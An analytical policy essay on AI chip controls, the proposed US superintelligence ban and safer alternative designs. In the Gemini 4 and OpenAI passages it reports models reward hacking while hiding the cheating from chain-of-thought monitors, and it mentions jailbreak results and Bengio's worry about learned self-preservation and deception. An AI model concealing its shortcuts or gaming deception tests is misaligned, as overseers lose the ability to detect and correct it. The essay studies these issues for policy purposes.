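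On 19 November 2026 the US restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips overseas. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access …* (2026) that companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

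These are predictions, and Chinese companies that want the US to soften the rule have a reason to present it as harmful. But the predictions fit the economic models in which a limit works better once it also covers the places where restricted work can move. They also suggest that efficient methods have not fully replaced chips, since losing access to the overseas data centres would hardly matter if they had.

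### More efficient does not mean safer

The chip controls gave developers a reason to use fewer or different chips, but not to make models harder to misuse or easier to control. DeepSeek became more efficient without becoming as safe as the American models it was tested against. In September 2025, CAISI, a US government testing centre, used a common technique to trick models into answering harmful requests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to the government that imposed the controls, and nothing in the test suggests that the controls caused the weakness.

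More efficient training can weaken safety rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" and so needs extra testing. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold, according to a standard estimate that multiplies a model's active parameters by its training tokens and then by six. The European Commission can still put an individual model in the stricter category, but the automatic test will miss a growing number of capable models as training requires less computation.

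## Could bans on AI methods steer research toward safer designs?

Bans on AI methods could steer some research towards safer designs, but the main US proposal is poorly suited to this. It would ban systems for what they can do, so it could outlaw safer designs along with dangerous ones. Safer designs also can't yet replace many of the AI agents that companies sell, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

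### The proposed bans

The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute is the broadest proposal. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported on it in its newsletter. The statement doesn't specify a method, a threshold or a penalty, so developers can't tell which of their current projects would have to stop.

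Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the sponsors' summary (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), it would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It would also ban AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

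The bill goes further and bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

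Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even inside a company. The government would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

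Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' own press release supports this reading, since it says today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. It would then have a better chance of a hearing, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto it.

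Casar has also suggested a shorter bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he called this an important priority for the new Congress and said it might win some Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar ban that would last until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

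A ban on recursive self-improvement is the closest of these to a ban on a method, because it forbids a way of building AI regardless of what the resulting system can do. But lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix an error in training software is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company whose models design, train and test their successors without human help. A ban that covered the engineer would stop much ordinary work, but developers might avoid a ban on only fully automated research by keeping a few people involved. According to Reason, the Sanders and Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

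### AI that explains without acting

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories of the 2025 statement, has also proposed a substitute for the systems it would ban. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that today's models may pick up goals such as self-preservation by imitating human writing, and may learn to deceive people when developers reward pleasing answers.

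A Scientist AI would explain its data instead of imitating it. Suppose a web page says that a drug cures headaches. An ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. A Scientist AI would record only that someone wrote this, then compare possible explanations, such as that the drug works, the writer is mistaken, or the writer is selling the drug.

The design has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An "inference machine" answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world.

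Developers could also use it to check the actions of an AI agent. In an invented example, an agent proposes to delete some old files, and the Scientist AI has two theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The files have a backup | 90% | 0.1% |
| These are the only copies | 10% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 6%, so the system blocks the deletion if the developer's limit is 1%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

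The published evidence for this design is mainly mathematical results and small experiments. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a system like this can put an upper limit on the chance that an action causes harm. One condition is that the correct theory is among those the system considers, which is hard to ensure outside a laboratory. The researchers tested the method on a simple gambling game in which some choices cause an explosion.

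In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI with about $30 million, a fraction of the cost of building a leading AI system.

Companies already use simpler checking systems. In early 2025, Anthropic tested a pair of AI classifiers that screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers for dangerous content. The success rate of attempts to trick the model fell from 86% to 4.4%, while the cost of running the model rose by about 24%. The classifiers don't reason about competing theories, so this is evidence that separate checks can help, but not that a Scientist AI would work.

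### Narrow tools

Another option is to build AI that does one job well and leaves decisions to people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, broad ability and autonomy in one system. A "tool AI" would lack at least one of these.

Narrow tools have the best record of the three designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of the system's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. GraphCast, another DeepMind system, can produce a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

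These successes weaken one objection to a ban. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, warned that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and productivity. Narrow tools could provide some of those medical and scientific benefits. But they work best where researchers have a clearly defined problem and plenty of good data. They would be less useful for choosing which diseases to study or for running a whole research project.

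A narrow tool can also be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with an AI system for designing medicines, which normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The system had no goals or autonomy, so a ban on agents would not have covered it. Replacing agents with tools like this could be a regrettable substitution.

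### Designs with mathematical guarantees

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set out a third approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to prevent
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions will stay within the specification, according to the world model.

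This approach is easiest to use for software. A developer could ask an AI to write a program and a proof that the program never leaks a password. A small, trusted program then checks every step of the proof, and the developer runs the AI's program only if the proof is correct. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it works, because a false proof would fail the check.

Programmers have used such proofs for years. In 2009, a group in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. Proving this for about 8,700 lines of code took roughly 20 person-years. AI models can now write computer-checked proofs of difficult theorems, so this kind of work should take much less labour. The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million towards a programme to develop the approach for AI that controls physical systems such as power grids.

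Proving properties of a neural network directly is harder. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for experimental networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 processing units, while a large language model has billions of weights.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof applies only to a model of the world. Someone can define a password leak exactly, but nobody has a complete model of how a new molecule affects the human body. Even a correct proof of the molecule's safety would be worthless if the model left out an important reaction. Formal verification is therefore most limited in biology and politics, where some of the worst feared harms would occur, and more promising for software and well-understood machines.

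### Delaying some technologies and advancing others

The idea behind all three designs is differential technology development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues define it in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) as changing the order in which technologies arrive so that some reduce the risks of others. Governments and funders might delay a risky technology, but they could also speed up:

- safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous, as a check on an AI agent's actions would
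- defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects, such as software that repairs security flaws before an attacker finds them
- substitute technologies, which provide similar benefits with less risk, as a Scientist AI might.

A ban only delays the work it restricts. A similar argument in economics supports combining a restriction with a research subsidy. The proposed superintelligence ban could give developers a reason to look for a substitute, but LawZero would still need money for chips and staff.

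One difficulty is knowing early enough which technologies to delay. In 1980 David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but is usually hard to change by the time people understand its harms. Sandbrink and colleagues want funders to try to predict these harms anyway, so their approach depends on forecasts that are often wrong.

Another is that safety research can speed up the risky technology. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short video clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which made AI far more popular and attracted a lot of investment. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research, argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI progress only a little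 and had been worthwhile overall.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests rise with models' general ability. A funder relying on those tests might pay for more capable AI while believing the money was going to safety. The same could happen with a subsidy for Scientist AI, since better predictions are useful to everyone, including developers of agents.

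### Would the safer designs be legal?

The Sanders and Casar bill, as Reason quotes it, could ban a successful Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up science, including AI safety research, but the bill treats the ability to greatly speed up AI research as a precursor trait. If the system became as capable as people across many subjects, it would also meet the sponsors' definition of superintelligence, which does not mention goals or autonomy. A drug-design tool like Urbina's might fall under the bill's weapons trait.

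Writing the ban this way makes sense because a system that only answers questions can become an agent with very little extra work. A short program could repeatedly query the system for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action and feed back the result. A law that banned only agents would still allow people to build the question-answering system, which is the most difficult part of building an agent.

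A ban on AI agents would give developers a reason to choose other designs, but it would be easy to evade. A ban on capabilities would be harder to evade, but it would give developers little reason to choose one design over another, because any system that is capable enough would be illegal whatever its design.

The approval process for advanced AI might offer a compromise. The new department could require less testing of systems that take no actions, or allow agents only if an independent system checks each risky step. This would resemble the 1970s rules that let biologists use lighter precautions with weakened bacteria. But the department would write its rules only after the pause began, so developers would not know at first which designs would qualify.

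### Could they replace the agents people pay for?

The theory of directed technical change predicts that redirection is easiest when customers can readily swap one product for the other. How readily they could replace an agent depends on the job:

| Job | Could a system that takes no actions replace an agent? |
|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes, a narrow tool already does this |
| Advising a doctor on a diagnosis | Mostly, because the doctor makes the decision |
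| Repairing a large piece of software | Partly, but a person would have to carry out or approve each step |
| Stopping a cyberattack within seconds | No, unless an automatic system acts on the advice |

Having a person approve each step can take up most of the time that an agent saves. If a software repair takes 500 steps and a person spends a minute on each, the approvals take more than eight hours. A company could require approval for only the riskiest steps, but then the system would be an agent again, because it would take the other steps on its own.

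The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Agents save their users work, and they may also learn faster because they can choose which information to collect. A Scientist AI could narrow the gap in learning by working out which experiment would be most informative and leaving people to run it. But agents would still save users more work, which is what many customers are paying for.

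A Scientist AI used as a check on agents complements them. A complete ban on agents would remove this use, whereas a rule requiring checks would create a market for it. Such a rule seems more likely to attract commercial investment, but supporters of a ban may not accept it because it leaves agents in use.

### Learning from the restricted systems

Safer designs also depend on research into ordinary models. Bengio told the Guardian in 2025 that LawZero would start from open-source AI models, and that a system for checking an agent must be at least as smart as the agent. Researchers also need misbehaving agents to test such a system, much as scientists needed embryonic stem cells to develop and check iPS cells.

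The bill prohibits possessing a system with a precursor trait. If today's leading models already have one, as the sponsors' press release suggests, safety researchers could lose access to them too, unless the law exempted supervised laboratories. A ban that froze AI at today's level would cause these researchers few problems, because they could keep using existing models.

### What a regulator could see

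Regulators can detect a large AI data centre from its power use and cooling equipment, but these don't reveal what its chips are computing. The same chips can train a narrow weather model or a general-purpose agent. Recursive self-improvement would be even harder to spot, because it would look much like a company's normal research.

Disclosure would help. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against superintelligence, describes a separate Senate bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI give the government their data, weights and system designs before deployment. But a developer could use a model for its own research for months before deploying it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly save a copy of the weights they are training. Inspectors could compare these copies with the developer's records to check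 whether the training had followed the rules. This would require chip makers to cooperate, and it would reveal more about how a model was trained than about how people used it afterwards.

A rule can also hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps developers notice when a model is cheating on a task. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

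Judged only by the written reasoning, the penalty appeared much more effective than it was. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result came from a single accident, but OpenAI researchers had found much the same in a deliberate 2025 experiment. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating without mentioning its plans.

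The bill's ban on systems that deceive humans could create the same problem. A developer facing prison would have a strong reason to train a model until it passed every test for deception. That training might make the model honest, or it might teach the model to deceive people only in ways the tests miss. Companies can also design products to pass a test without following the rule behind it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted.

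Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and by forbidding developers to train on the evidence that inspectors rely on. Restricting something that a developer can't easily disguise, such as the number of chips in a training run, is also safer, though inspectors would learn much less about a system's design from it.

### If only one country bans the method

A US ban would cover many of the leading developers, and its wording would close some of the gaps that stem cell researchers used. It would also apply to privately funded research. Depending on how courts applied it, the ban on funding could stop American investors from paying for the same work abroad.

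Large data centres are harder to move than researchers, which would slow relocation. But a ban would leave American companies with expensive chips they could no longer use for their most profitable work. The companies would then have a reason to sell or rent the chips to foreign developers, unless the government restricted that as well.

Chinese developers would probably continue, though more slowly if they lost access to American chips and models. Trump describes AI as a race with China that the US must win, and some people in the AI industry object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, Casar told reporters.

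The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Anthropic has also called for the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. Their support matters because scientists' agreement with the aim helped make the 1970s limits on genetic engineering work.

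### How long a substitute could take

AI is improving so quickly that even a short delay matters. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

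After the ozone treaty, patents on substitute chemicals took about two years to rise clearly. If AI continued to improve at its recent pace, the time horizon would double nearly seven times in two years, so a 27-hour horizon would become about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A substitute that could replace today's agents would be far behind the agents available in countries without the ban. The trend may not last that long, and it describes software tasks better than most other work.

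This pace makes an early limit more valuable if it covers every leading developer, because the restricted methods would stop improving and the permitted ones would have a fixed level of performance to match. If the limit covers only some developers, the restricted methods keep improving elsewhere, and customers and researchers have more reason to move to the developers still working on them.

A ban on recursive self-improvement could slow AI progress. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. If a worldwide ban on this use of AI halved the rate of progress, time horizons would grow about tenfold in two years instead of a hundredfold.

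But AI could also speed up the search for substitutes. It could write safety proofs that once took people years, test thousands of possible checks on agents, and look for mistakes in a Scientist AI's theories. With this help, two years of research might achieve much more than two years of research on ozone-safe chemicals did. A strict ban on using AI to improve AI would rule out some of this help, because a Scientist AI is itself an AI system.

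Lawmakers could allow AI-assisted research on approved safer designs while banning it for more capable agents. Inspectors would then have to tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same experiment can improve both. Some of the work would also remain slow, because a hospital or power company would still need to test a new system before relying on it, and AI can't do much to shorten a trial that has to last a year.
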